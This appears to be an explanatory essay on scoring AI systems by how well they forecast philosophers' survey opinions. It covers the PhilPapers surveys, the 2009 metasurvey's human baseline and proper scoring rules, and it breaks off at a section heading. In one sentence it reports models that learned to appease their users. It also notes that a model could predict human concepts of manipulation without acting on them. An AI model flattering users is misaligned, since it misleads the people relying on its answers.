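# Predicting expert philosophical opinion as a test of AI competence

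## The problem the test is meant to solve, and the surveys it uses

Philosophers still disagree about most of the questions they study, so there is no agreed set of answers for grading an AI system's philosophical ability. One alternative is a prediction test, which scores the system on how closely it forecasts experts' recorded opinions or ratings. The system might have to estimate what share of philosophers think free will is compatible with a deterministic universe, or what mark an expert gave to a particular objection. The test ignores any opinions the system might report as its own. The systems tested are mostly language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and can then answer questions in ordinary prose.

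### Why philosophical skill is hard to recognise

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) defines a question as "conceptual" when nobody can realistically get access to the true answer and there is no widely accepted method for settling it, but people can still make progress by debating arguments. Whether free will exists is a conceptual question, but whether the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers, is true is not, because mathematicians agree on what would count as a proof. Many real problems mix the two kinds. Someone choosing a voting rule can work out mathematically whether a list of desirable properties is inconsistent, but whether those properties capture what people mean by a fair election is a conceptual question.

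Philosophy lecturers mark essays without an answer key. But they have to be able to tell a good argument from a bad one, and that ability is a large part of what the essay tests. A marker who overlooks an equivocation will pass an essay that relies on it, and may mark down a student who spotted it. Finding a better marker doesn't help much unless somebody can already tell which markers are better.

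*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute, uses the term "fuzzy tasks" for work that lacks clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Averaging the judgements of many markers helps when their mistakes are random, but if the markers share a blind spot, adding more of them makes everyone more confident without correcting the error.

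The people who worry most about this are hoping to hand conceptual work over to AI. One of them is Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes on this subject in his own name. His essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* sorts research by how people check it. Some projects can be judged by whether a number goes up. What he calls normal science can be checked with experiments and proofs. In conceptual research, evaluators have to rely on "just thinking about it", and he considers humanity's record of reaching agreement that way much weaker. His standard examples include philosophy and parts of alignment research, the effort to make AI systems behave safely and as people intend. He wants AI to take on that alignment research too, because human researchers are slow and scarce. But a laboratory that can't tell deep conceptual work from work that merely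 sounds right will gain little from an AI that produces a lot of either.

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith gives a more specific reason. Much of philosophy consists in deciding how a concept that works well enough in familiar cases extends to strange ones, and advanced AI systems will meet many strange cases. His main example is manipulation. Brainwashing clearly counts, but emotional rhetoric is a less clear case. A system that can predict how a person will respond to every possible phrasing of a question has an ability no human persuader has ever had. It can't always ask the person for guidance, because the wording of the request may determine the reply.

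He distinguishes the capability to do philosophy in a way humans would endorse on reflection from the disposition to do it that way. He expects sufficiently advanced systems to eventually acquire the capability by default, and thinks the disposition is the harder part. Prediction tests provide evidence only about capability, because a system could predict exactly how philosophers would extend the concept of manipulation without those predictions affecting how it acts.

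Carlsmith also explains why philosophy is worse off than other conceptual fields. People who forecast distant events can practise on nearer ones and check their results, but philosophy, and especially ethics, has no such feedback. One can observe where consensus forms, but the consensus may still be wrong.

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, the team behind the 2025 dataset, now work at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (2026), they point out that developers train models on abundant data with reliable feedback, so models tend to do worse at tasks where nobody can check the answer by experiment or proof. Much of the work of reducing AI risk consists of such tasks. Once models can do them at expert level, they might produce far more than people do unaided, so it matters a good deal whether models reach that level before dangerous capabilities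 arrive. Developers might get them there sooner by working on this skill in particular, but doing so first requires a way to measure it.

### Three things a system might forecast

"Predicting expert opinion" covers three tasks that are easy to run together.

In the most direct version of the test, the system forecasts an opinion distribution, meaning the share of a group that holds each available answer to a question. A language model can do this by filling in PhilPapers' *The Philosophical Metasurvey* (2009), a form on which philosophers guessed the results of a survey of their profession. For "Aesthetic value: objective or subjective?", respondents had to estimate the percentages of the target group that would accept or lean towards "objective", accept or lean towards "subjective", and respond in any other way.

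Alternatively, the tester tells a language model to answer the survey as a particular philosopher would, say an ethicist born in the 1960s with a British doctorate, and compares its answers with that person's. Adding up the answers of many simulated philosophers gives a distribution too, but a model can be accurate about most individuals and inaccurate about the group, or the reverse. In a 2020 survey, 59.2% of philosophers favoured compatibilism, the view that free will and determinism can both be true. A model that made every simulated philosopher a compatibilist would be right about most of the individuals but would wrongly imply that the profession is unanimous. Another model could reproduce the 59.2% figure without correctly identifying which philosophers are compatibilists. Predicting individuals' answers is feasible because their views on different philosophical questions are correlated.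 *What do philosophers believe?* (Bourget and Chalmers 2014) found that a few underlying components predict much of the variation in philosophers' answers.

In another kind of test, the system reads a text that states a position, along with a critique of it, and has to predict the ratings that experts gave the critique. This is appealing because people who will never agree about a conclusion can often agree about an argument, particularly when they read it alongside the text it replies to. Cooper and colleagues imagine Alice proposing utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall, and Bob objecting. Bob might say that the theory breaks down when the amounts of value at stake are infinite, or he might describe a case in which sacrificing one person to save several seems wrong, suggesting that something besides consequences matters. People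 can see, without knowing whether utilitarianism is true, that the objection from infinity becomes nearly irrelevant if Alice limited her claim to finite cases, or that the objection from sacrifice challenges something more central to the theory. The team's dataset, LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), contains expert ratings of critiques like Bob's.

Asking a model to predict expert opinion differs from asking for its own views. If a model replies that aesthetic value is objective, nobody can mark the reply right or wrong. The reply may also owe more to the developer's training choices than to any reasoning. Cooper and colleagues mention models that have learned to appease their users, and suggest that safety training could make a model worse at questioning widely accepted ideas. In another of their benchmarks, they check a model's stated views for consistency, and a model fails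 if, for instance, it gives "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. But consistent views can still be false. A forecaster needs no view of her own, and a competent one should be able to predict that most of the profession rejects something she believes.

Tests that use rated arguments separate judging an argument from predicting people's opinions of it less clearly than they seem to. The LMCA team has the model rate a critique on the same scales the human raters used, then compares the two sets of ratings. A model could match the human ratings closely by judging the critique well or by guessing what these particular raters would say, and it would get the same score.

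### The PhilPapers surveys

The main record of how philosophers' opinions divide is a pair of surveys that David Bourget and David Chalmers ran through PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work. For the first, in November 2009, they wrote to the regular faculty of 99 leading departments. *On the Results of the PhilPapers Surveys* reports 931 respondents from a target group of 1,974, or 47% (their 2014 paper puts the group at 1,972). They took 89 of the departments from the *Philosophical Gourmet Report*, a ranking of graduate programmes, and chose the other ten for comparable strength in analytic philosophy, the tradition that dominates English-speaking universities. Of the 99 departments, 62 were in the United States and 18 in Britain. The results are therefore a much better guide to analytic philosophy than to philosophy as a whole, as Bourget and Chalmers acknowledge.

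Each of the 30 questions consisted of a topic and a few labels, such as "Mind: physicalism or non-physicalism?" Respondents could accept an answer or lean towards it, and the headline percentages add those two groups together. They could also choose from many other responses, such as accepting both answers, rejecting both, calling the question too unclear, denying that there is a fact of the matter, or saying they didn't know the issue well enough. In *On the Conception and Design of the PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers defend the bare labels by arguing that any longer explanation would have been tendentious and would itself have needed explaining. But the labels are ambiguous. Two philosophers who tick "naturalism" may mean different things by it, so a forecaster has to guess how they read the word as well as what they believe.

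For the 2020 survey, Bourget and Chalmers invited a broader group than in 2009, 7,685 philosophers in all, including people outside the main English-speaking countries who publish in English. Of these, 1,785 (23%) completed it. This rate was much lower than in 2009, so the respondents could differ more from the people who ignored the invitation. The survey had grown to 100 questions, of which everyone was asked 40. Each of the other 60 went to a random sixth of the respondents, who could then choose to answer more. Just over half went through all 100.

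Here are some of the 2020 results. Rows can add up to slightly more than 100% because respondents could endorse more than one answer.

| Question | Accept or lean towards | Other |
|---|---|---|
| External world | Non-sceptical realism 79.5%, idealism 6.6%, scepticism 5.4% | 9.8% |
| Aesthetic value | Objective 43.5%, subjective 40.6% | 18.9% |
| Trolley problem | Switch 63.4%, don't switch 13.3% | 23.4% |
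| Footbridge | Push 22.0%, don't push 56.0% | 22.0% |
| Newcomb's problem | Two boxes 39.0%, one box 31.2% | 30.2% |
| Sleeping Beauty | One-third 27.7%, one-half 18.6% | 53.4% |

No answer to any of the 40 main questions drew a bigger majority than non-sceptical realism, the view that a world exists outside our minds and that we can know about it. The profession is almost evenly split on aesthetic value. The last two rows are puzzles about rational choice and probability. In Newcomb's problem, you can take a closed box alone or take it together with a second box that holds a small sum. A very reliable predictor has put a large prize in the closed box only if it foresaw that you would take that box alone. The question is whether to take one box or both. In Sleeping Beauty, experimenters wake someone once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she cannot remember any earlier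 waking. The question is how probable she should think heads is when she wakes. Over half of those who responded to the Sleeping Beauty question chose neither of the standard answers.

The "other" column is not directly comparable between the two surveys, because the 2020 percentages leave out people who skipped a question or said they were unfamiliar with it, whereas the 2009 results count them as "other". On Newcomb's problem, the 2020 figures cover only about 1,070 of the 1,785 respondents. If the remaining 700 or so were counted as "other", the share of two-boxers would fall from 39% to about 23%, and "other" would rise from 30% to nearly 60%.

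Normative ethics, which asks for the best general theory of right action, poses a similar problem. If one counts every philosopher who endorses a theory, deontology (an ethics of duties) leads consequentialism (an ethics of outcomes) by 32.1% to 30.6%. If one counts only those who endorse a single theory, consequentialism leads by 21.4% to 19.7%. A forecaster who doesn't know which count the scorer uses can lose points for reasons unrelated to philosophy.

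The distributions of answers also change slowly. On the 30 questions asked in both surveys, the largest swing among comparable departments in eleven years was 7.5 points. A model trained on the 2009 results therefore has a good approximation of many of the 2020 results. Both sets of results are freely available online, so contamination (the presence of a test's answers in a model's training data) is a constant problem for any test that uses them.

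### What a good forecast might show

Prediction tests are useful partly because someone who can't judge philosophical arguments can still score the system. The scorer only has to compare a forecast of, say, 40% with a survey result of 56%. The specialists surveyed, who have spent years on the questions, judge the arguments.

Forecasting the result looks much harder to do without philosophy, at least when the system has not already seen it. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge. In both cases one death prevents five, but 63.4% of philosophers would divert the trolley and only 22.0% would push the man. A forecaster who knew only how much philosophers care about saving the greater number would predict the same result for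 both. To predict the gap, a forecaster has to notice what differs between the cases and judge how much weight philosophers give it.

Only 5.4% of the philosophers surveyed favour scepticism about the external world, although philosophers have written about it for centuries. Bourget and Chalmers observe that contemporary philosophers often use scepticism as a step in a reductio, where the fact that a theory leads to scepticism counts against the theory. A forecaster who went by the volume of discussion, without seeing how the sceptical argument is used, could easily overestimate the view's support.

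The test is based on the claim that specialists divide as they do partly because of the arguments. Most of them know the main considerations, and the split reflects how persuasive they find them. Predicting the split on a new question would then require knowing the arguments and the standard replies, and having some sense of which ones persuade people, which is a big part of knowing a field. Professional philosophers don't necessarily have this ability, since those who guessed their colleagues' answers in 2009 were often far off.

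The basic worry is that a system could earn a perfect score without being able to tell a good argument from a popular one. A forecast counts as correct when it matches what philosophers believe, whether or not they are right, so the system could succeed by modelling the profession's habits. Bourget and Chalmers wrote that survey votes are "likely to be a poor guide to philosophical truth".

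## How well philosophers predict one another's views

In the 2009 metasurvey, philosophers guessed the results of the first PhilPapers survey. Their accuracy is the human baseline for any test that asks a language model to forecast the same results, and it was low. Professors at leading departments missed the true percentages by about 15 points on average, and on the two-answer questions they did barely better than they would have by answering 50:50 every time.

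### What the philosophers had to guess

People were supposed to answer the main survey before the metasurvey. The metasurvey had 727 respondents, including 216 members of the target faculty (the regular staff of the 99 departments), 221 other philosophers with a faculty post or a doctorate, and 210 graduate students. The PhilPapers form specified whose answers to predict, linked to a list of the departments and let respondents skip questions. Bourget and Chalmers considered offering a prize for the most accurate forecast, but decided that it might encourage people to guess when they had no idea.

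Respondents consistently underestimated how many colleagues would give an "other" response, such as being undecided, instead of one of the standard answers. Bourget and Chalmers suspected that this reflected how people fill in surveys more than their philosophical views. They therefore removed the "other" responses from both the guesses and the results, and rescaled the remaining answers to add up to 100%. A model's error is comparable with the philosophers' only if it is calculated the same way.

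In the main survey's question about aesthetic value, 41.0% of the target faculty accepted or leaned towards "objective", 34.5% chose "subjective" and 24.5% gave some other response. Excluding the other responses, subjectivists made up 34.5 out of 75.5, or 45.7%. The target faculty's average guess for this share was 67.7%, which was 22.0 points too high and wrongly put subjectivists in the majority. Individual guesses were off by an average of 24.4 points, ignoring direction. The two figures are close because almost all of the error was in the same direction.

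On Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the average guess was that 60.0% of those who picked a side would take both boxes, and the true figure was 59.6%. Individual guesses were still off by 15.7 points on average, but some were much too high and others much too low, so the errors cancelled out.

These are the answers that the target faculty misjudged most as a group, with Newcomb's problem for comparison (rounding accounts for differences of 0.1):

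| Answer | Average guess | Actual | Group error | Average individual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic value is subjective | 67.7% | 45.7% | +22.0 | 24.4 |
| Some sentences are true by meaning alone (the analytic-synthetic distinction) | 50.0% | 70.6% | −20.6 | 23.2 |
| Science describes a real world, including parts nobody can observe (scientific realism) | 67.0% | 86.6% | −19.6 | 20.3 |
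| One ought to divert the trolley | 70.5% | 89.9% | −19.5 | 20.8 |
| Moral judgements can be true or false (cognitivism) | 60.1% | 79.5% | −19.4 | 21.3 |
| Laws of nature are more than regularities (non-Humeanism) | 52.1% | 69.8% | −17.8 | 20.4 |
| Some knowledge does not depend on experience (a priori knowledge) | 62.3% | 79.5% | −17.2 | 20.3 |
| Newcomb's problem: take both boxes | 60.0% | 59.6% | +0.4 | 15.7 |

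Across all the questions, the average individual error was 14.79 points. On a question with two answers, that is roughly the difference between expecting an even split and finding 65:35. Going by the paper's histogram, about a quarter of the guesses were within five points of the correct figure, and more than a quarter were off by more than 20.

For the 21 of 30 questions that had two standard answers, the errors listed by Bourget and Chalmers average 16.5 points for the individual philosopher. Someone who knew nothing about the profession and answered 50:50 every time would have been off by 17.4. A model could therefore match the typical professor on these questions with almost no information about the profession. The philosophers' pooled guess is a much harder target. Averaging everybody's guesses on each question before comparing them with the result reduces the error to 10.0 points. Philosophers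 collectively knew a fair amount about their profession's views, but that knowledge was scattered among them and few individuals had put it together.

The philosophers usually knew which side was ahead, but they tended to think their profession was more evenly divided than it is. They expected the wrong leader on only four of the 30 questions. On 16 others they foresaw the majority but underestimated its size by 4 to 21 points, and on another three they expected a close result where one side had a large majority. They overestimated the leading view on two questions, where they underestimated support for rationalism about knowledge and for the view that the mind is not purely physical. The remaining five group estimates were almost exactly right.

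### Who guessed best

Professional philosophers outside the target group had an average error of 16.66 points, 1.9 points worse than those inside it. The difference is statistically significant but small, and those in the target group were predicting the answers of people in departments like their own. Bourget and Chalmers give no corresponding figure for graduate students, so their paper doesn't show whether faculty did better than students. Among the target faculty, younger philosophers tended to predict more accurately. Year of birth had the strongest correlation with accuracy of any trait the survey recorded, at 0.286, but this accounts for only about 8% of the variation in scores.

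It is also hard to say whether specialists are better forecasters. PhilPapers' *Highest linear correlations* relates people's accuracy over the whole metasurvey to their fields. Philosophers of language did a little better than others (0.111), while specialists in social and political philosophy (−0.171) and nineteenth-century philosophy (−0.19) did worse. Only the 216 target faculty who took the metasurvey have an accuracy score, and a correlation of 0.11 in a group that small could easily be chance. These figures also don't show whether an ethicist predicts the ethics questions better than a logician does. The nearest thing to evidence on that is an anecdotal remark in *How did you do on the Metasurvey?*, a forum thread where participants compared their scores. Kerr (2009) wrote there that some groups of specialists were much better than others at predicting the views of people in their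 own field.

Specialist knowledge could mislead a forecaster. Among the target faculty who picked a side, 26% of specialists in aesthetics were subjectivists about aesthetic value, compared with 46% of everyone else. A specialist who assumed that the wider profession thought like her fellow specialists would have greatly underestimated support for subjectivism. The target faculty as a whole estimated that support at 68%, which was far too high and suggests that they were not simply deferring to specialists.

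### Why the guesses were wrong

Bourget and Chalmers offer few explanations for philosophers' errors in predicting one another's views, and they found evidence against the most obvious one, that people overestimate how many others agree with them. On average, respondents underestimated the support for their own answers by 2.5 points and overestimated the support for rival answers by 1.4. Beforehand, one contributor to the PhilPapers forum had wondered whether philosophers would overestimate or underestimate agreement with their views, since they often seem to feel like "a lonely voice of truth in a crowd of errors". The result may instead reflect a general tendency to underestimate the support for majority views. Since most people hold the majority view, most would then underestimate the support for their own.

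People who accepted a priori knowledge, or who would divert the trolley, were more accurate overall at predicting other philosophers' views, and these were among the views whose support the group most underestimated. This pattern still looks a bit like projection. Bourget and Chalmers call the overlap striking but do not explain it.

Respondents may also have had the wrong group in mind. Someone on the PhilPapers forum compared the survey's populations and found that large majorities among the target faculty were usually somewhat smaller among graduate students and among faculty elsewhere. The students even favoured aesthetic subjectivism and nominalism (the denial that abstract objects such as numbers exist), two of the answers that the target faculty wrongly expected to be most popular. A professor who based her predictions on everyone she argues with, including her students, would therefore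 tend to underestimate the majorities in the leading departments. This explanation is speculative, but it fits the direction of most of the errors.

Mistakes of this kind can also sustain themselves. Bourget and Chalmers suggest that a field's "received wisdom" depends less on what most people believe than on what most people think the majority believes. They imagine a philosopher who accepts the analytic-synthetic distinction but leaves it out of an article because she thinks a large majority of her colleagues reject it. If many authors did that, readers would seldom see anyone rely on the distinction and would keep underestimating its support.

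### AI researchers guessing about themselves

Philosophers are not unusual in this. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that works on human language. The survey ran in May and June 2022, and the results cover 327 researchers who said they had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. Respondents said whether they agreed with each of a series of controversial statements, then guessed what share of such researchers would agree. They guessed by choosing one of five ranges, from 0–20% to 80–100%, and the team scored each range as its midpoint.

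Respondents were most wrong about scale. One statement was that existing techniques, given the computing power and data that could become available this century, would be enough to solve any important practical problem in the field. Respondents guessed that 47% would agree, but only 17% did. About half thought that some important problems would require explicit representations of linguistic structure, and 61% expected linguistics or cognitive science to inspire at least one of the five most-cited systems of 2030. The group underestimated support for these less fashionable views by 12 to 19 points. In addition, 67% thought that most work in their own field was of dubious scientific value, and the group's guess was off by 19 points.

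Respondents predicted views on the famous controversies well. For example, they guessed that 49% would agree that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense, and 51% did. Perhaps they had heard both sides of that argument so often that they knew it was unresolved.

Michael and colleagues attribute the errors mostly to how researchers hear about one another's opinions. Conferences and social media amplify prominent voices, and people choose to spend time with others who resemble them. Enthusiasm about scaling was prominent in 2022 and may have been mistaken for consensus. Critics of the field's standards may have kept quiet in public, or colleagues may have dismissed the outspoken ones as unrepresentative. Confidence was no guide to accuracy. The few respondents who called themselves completely confident had the highest average error, at 20.9 points, and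 the "slightly confident" group had the lowest, at 18.5. The completely confident group did significantly worse only than the slightly confident one.

These errors are not directly comparable with the philosophers' 14.8 points, because someone who picked the correct range could still be as much as 10 points off. A more serious problem is that the 327 respondents were only about 5% of the eligible researchers, 73% of them worked in academia, and many had found the survey through Twitter. Academics and industry researchers disagreed sharply on some questions. For instance, 82% of academics said that private firms have too much influence, compared with 58% of people in industry. Some of the guesses may therefore have been closer to the field's actual views than the survey results were. But only an extreme bias in the sample could explain a 30-point gap on scaling.

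### What a low human score implies

Being good at philosophy doesn't seem to require predicting the profession's views well. Most of the target faculty predicted them poorly, and few people would conclude that the staff of the leading departments aren't good at philosophy. As a group, these philosophers underestimated support for compatibilism by 12.7 points, even though they know the standard arguments about free will and many teach them every year. Knowing the arguments evidently isn't enough to know how many colleagues each one has persuaded.

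A model with an average error of 8 points is therefore a better forecaster than the typical professor, but not necessarily a better philosopher. The professor lost points because she was wrong about what other philosophers think, which her job rarely gives her any reason to check, not because she reasoned badly about free will. Similarly, a journal editor with mediocre philosophical judgement might forecast the survey better than any of her contributors because she has read thousands of submissions.

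The metasurvey shows that a group selected for philosophical ability can be poor at forecasting philosophers' views. It can't show that the two abilities are unrelated, because nobody measured how good the respondents were at philosophy. The best philosophers among them may have forecast somewhat better than the rest.

A supporter of prediction tests can reply that the human scores were low for reasons largely unrelated to the task itself. The respondents had no earlier survey to learn from, no feedback and no prize, and they had to produce about a hundred percentages after filling in another questionnaire. Some took shortcuts. One participant in the thread *How did you do on the Metasurvey?* had treated nearly the whole survey as a single contest between classical and newer positions, assumed that the profession was about equally split, and guessed much the same percentages for most questions.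 This participant finished 575th out of 728, with an average error of 18.6 points. But according to a post on the PhilPapers forum, even an organiser who had seen results from the test versions wrongly predicted substantial majorities for four views, including aesthetic subjectivism.

A forecasting test that reveals little about the relative abilities of two professors could still reveal something about those of two language models. Models don't tire partway through a questionnaire, and they have typically read far more philosophy than any professor. If several models have had access to much the same literature and answer every question with the same care, differences in data or effort can't explain why one forecasts better than another. The difference might then come from how well each model understands the arguments and their appeal.

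This is a reasonable defence, but it makes the human baseline nearly irrelevant. If philosophers scored badly because they lacked data and didn't try very hard, beating them is no achievement for a system without those limits. Models also differ in their data, so one with more contamination may score higher without understanding anything more deeply. To support the defence, a tester would need to show that models that forecast well on unfamiliar questions also do better at some other philosophical task, such as finding the flaw in a new argument.

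Better human data would help too. The second PhilPapers survey, in 2020, was a good opportunity to collect it because it added 70 new questions. But the organizers decided against another metasurvey because they thought it would be less interesting now that the first survey's results were well known. This was a fair concern about the 30 old questions, but it didn't apply to the new ones, which had no earlier results for philosophers to remember. As a result, there are no human forecasts on the new questions to compare with a model's.

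## How to score a forecast of expert opinion

Bourget and Chalmers scored the metasurvey by how many percentage points each guess was off. That works for a single share, but a ten-point error can be small or large. Guessing that 59% of philosophers are compatibilists when 69% are is a fairly mild error, but guessing that 15% are sceptics about the external world when 5% are overestimates a small minority by a factor of three. Statisticians have better ways to score a whole distribution at once.

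### The logarithmic score, the Brier score and divergence

Suppose someone picks a survey respondent at random and looks up her view of abstract objects, such as numbers. Platonists think these objects exist, and nominalists deny it. A forecast of 40% Platonism, 38% nominalism and 22% other gives a probability to each answer she might have chosen. Let qᵢ be the probability the forecast gives to answer i, and pᵢ the share of respondents who chose it.

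Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule "proper" if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the distribution they actually expect, and "strictly proper" if every other report does worse. Simply awarding qᵢ points, the probability placed on the expert's actual answer, is not proper. A forecaster who expects 40/38/22 would earn 0.40² + 0.38² + 0.22² = 0.35 on average by reporting those probabilities, but 0.40 by putting 100% on Platonism.

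The logarithmic score is ln qᵢ, the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast placed on the respondent's answer. The forecast above scores −0.92 if the respondent is a Platonist and −1.51 if she answers "other". The best possible score is zero, for a forecast that was certain of the right answer.

The proof that this rule is strictly proper uses the inequality ln x ≤ x − 1, in which the two sides are equal only when x is 1. A forecaster who expects the distribution p and reports it scores Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ on average. If she reports q instead, her average changes by Σ pᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ). By the inequality, this change is at most Σ pᵢ(qᵢ/pᵢ − 1) = Σ qᵢ − Σ pᵢ, which is zero because both sets of shares add up to 1. The change is zero only if every qᵢ equals pᵢ, so reporting anything other than p lowers her average score.

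The amount it costs is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

The divergence is measured in nats, short for "natural logarithm". If p is the survey result, the divergence is how far a forecast's average logarithmic score falls short of a perfect forecast's. Ranking models by divergence therefore gives the same order as ranking them by average logarithmic score.

The Brier score adds up the squared gaps between the forecast and the outcome, counting the chosen answer as 1 and the others as 0. Lower scores are better. The online text *Scoring Rules* shows that the penalty for answer i simplifies to 1 − 2qᵢ + Σ qⱼ². The middle term subtracts twice the naive reward, and the last term grows as the forecast concentrates probability on a few answers. Averaged over all respondents, the penalty equals Σ(qⱼ − pⱼ)² plus a quantity that doesn't depend on the forecast. The squared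 gaps are all zero only when q equals p, so the Brier score is also strictly proper.

Absolute error doesn't reward honest forecasts when the forecaster has to predict single answers. Someone who thinks an answer has a 40% chance minimises her expected absolute error by giving it 0%, although the teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) list absolute error beside the squared and logarithmic losses. Absolute error is less harmful when the target is the share of experts who choose each answer, as in the metasurvey. It then rewards an unsure forecaster for reporting the median of the shares she considers possible, whereas the other two rules reward the mean. Unlike the means, her medians for the different answers may not add up to 100%.

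Anyone comparing published scores has to check whether higher or lower is better. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), higher is better in Gneiting and Raftery's influential 2007 paper, but most of the newer literature uses the opposite convention.

### Why naming the most popular answer is too weak

In 2009, 39.3% of the target faculty accepted or leaned towards Platonism, 37.7% chose nominalism and 23.0% gave some other response. Here is how four forecasts of that result would do:

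| Forecast (Platonism / nominalism / other) | Right leader? | Divergence in nats | Sum of squared gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 / 38 / 22 | Yes | 0.0003 | 0.0002 |
| 37 / 40 / 23 | No | 0.0014 | 0.0011 |
| One third each | No leader | 0.026 | 0.016 |
| 70 / 20 / 10 | Yes | 0.20 | 0.14 |

For the 70/20/10 forecast, the three terms of the divergence are 0.393 × ln(0.393/0.70) = −0.227, 0.377 × ln(0.377/0.20) = 0.239 and 0.230 × ln(0.230/0.10) = 0.191, which add up to 0.20. For the 40/38/22 forecast, they are −0.0068, −0.0030 and 0.0101, which add up to about 0.0003.

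Scoring only the most popular answer would give both of these forecasts full marks, although one has about 700 times the divergence of the other. It would also fail the 37/40/23 forecast, which is far closer to the result than 70/20/10. Even a forecast of one third each, which takes no knowledge, has one eighth the divergence of 70/20/10.

A few respondents can also determine which view leads. In the earlier survey, Platonism beat nominalism by 366 votes to 351. The philosophers' pooled guess had nominalism ahead, so Bourget and Chalmers counted it as wrong. In the broader 2020 survey, nominalism led by 41.9% to 38.4%, so a test that scored only the leading view would have counted the same guess as right.

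Measures of general resemblance can also be too lenient. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts in Security* (2026) compares language models' survey answers with those of human security experts. Models could look similar to the experts on a relative measure, but most did much worse on a measure that penalised wrong proportions, partly because they gave rare answers too much weight.

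### Choices that change the ranking

The logarithmic score and divergence penalise a forecast infinitely if it gives zero probability to an answer that some experts chose. Suppose a forecast for the external world question gives 85% to non-sceptical realism, 5% to scepticism, 10% to other and nothing to idealism. Its divergence is infinite, because 40 of the 931 respondents were idealists. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (2026) handles this by mixing every distribution with 1% of a uniform one, which would reduce the divergence to about 0.09 nats. The omission has little effect on the Brier score, since the squared gaps sum to only 0.003. A tester should probably report both scores, and should fix the mixing percentage before seeing any forecasts, because it determines how heavily a zero is penalised.

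The order of the two distributions also matters, because divergence is asymmetric. *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025) warns that swapping the human and model distributions could reverse a conclusion about how representative a model is. The forecast with no idealists has infinite divergence when the survey result comes first in the formula, and 0.04 nats when the forecast comes first. Only the first version matches the logarithmic score. Some researchers use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. It is symmetric and always finite, but it doesn't match the logarithmic score.

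Neither score accounts for how close answers are to each other. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move and how far, so confusing "agree" with "strongly agree" counts as a smaller error than confusing it with "strongly disagree". This measure would be unsuitable for the headline figures, because Platonism, nominalism and "other" have no natural order, but it could suit the finer figures that separate accepting a view from leaning towards it. In 2009, 19.8% accepted Platonism and 19.5% only leaned towards it, and a forecaster who mixed up those two groups would have made a smaller mistake than one who mixed up Platonists and nominalists.

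### How much precision the survey allows

If the 931 respondents were a random sample from a very large population, the standard error on the Platonist share would be √(0.393 × 0.607 / 931), or about 1.6 percentage points, and the 95% interval would be about ±3.1 points. But the target group had only 1,972 members, and nearly half of them responded. If the forecast is about exactly that group, the standard error falls to 1.2 points and the interval to ±2.3. The appendix to Bourget and Chalmers's paper gives a 95% interval of ±1.3 points, which is narrower than either calculation gives, so it would be a poor threshold for calling one forecast better than another. None of these figures accounts for the possibility that nonrespondents have different views.

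The same noise affects the divergence. On a three-answer question, a forecaster who knew the exact split in the large population would still miss the sample's split by about 0.001 nats on average, and by more than 0.003 one time in twenty. Both figures roughly halve if the target is just the 1,972. In the table above, 70/20/10 falls well outside that margin and can be ruled out, but 40/38/22 and 37/40/23 both fall within it, so we can't tell from the survey which of those two is the better forecast of what philosophers think.

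Estimates from small groups are much noisier. Only 35 of the 931 respondents specialised in the philosophy of mathematics, so a 40% share among them has a standard error of about 8 points. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* deals with the same problem in groups as small as 15. It uses bootstrapping, which recomputes each model's error on many random resamples of the data, and ranks the worst cases by the lower end of the resulting interval so that a tiny group doesn't top the list by chance.

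Comparing two models adds another source of error, because a different set of questions might have favoured the model that scored worse. Resampling the questions as well accounts for this. Thirty questions provide less than thirty questions' worth of independent evidence, because philosophers' answers to different questions are correlated. A model that misjudges how many philosophers are naturalists will probably also misjudge how many are atheists or physicalists.

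### What a good score has to beat

A divergence of 0.05 nats means little without a baseline. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, asked language models to forecast Americans' answers to 59 four-option survey questions about the economy. They measured the share of respondents that a forecast placed under the wrong answer. Claude Opus 4.6 misplaced 14.2% on average, just over half the 27.1% misplaced by an even split across the four options. One of the smaller models misplaced 28.5%, which is worse than the even split.

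Forecasts of philosophical opinion need more than one baseline. On abstract objects, leaving out the "other" responses, the average metasurvey guess diverges from the result by 0.011 nats and a 50:50 guess by 0.0002, because the profession was split almost evenly. On the external world, the metasurvey average diverges by 0.06 nats and an even three-way guess by 0.70. A model may beat the uniform guess even if it has learned only that philosophers aren't sceptics, and it may beat the metasurvey just by being more cautious than the philosophers were on close questions. For questions that have been asked before, the old result is another baseline, and it is hard to beat because opinion changes so slowly.

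Comparison with a baseline can also show that a model with a good aggregate score is no better at predicting individuals. Ku, Hsu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* that most evaluations compare distributions and don't try to predict individuals. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) asked models for whole distributions of answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans, and the forecasts came very close to the real distributions. When the paper scored the same kind of forecast against individuals' answers, using the logarithmic and Brier scores, the models at best tied with the baseline.

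### Remembered results

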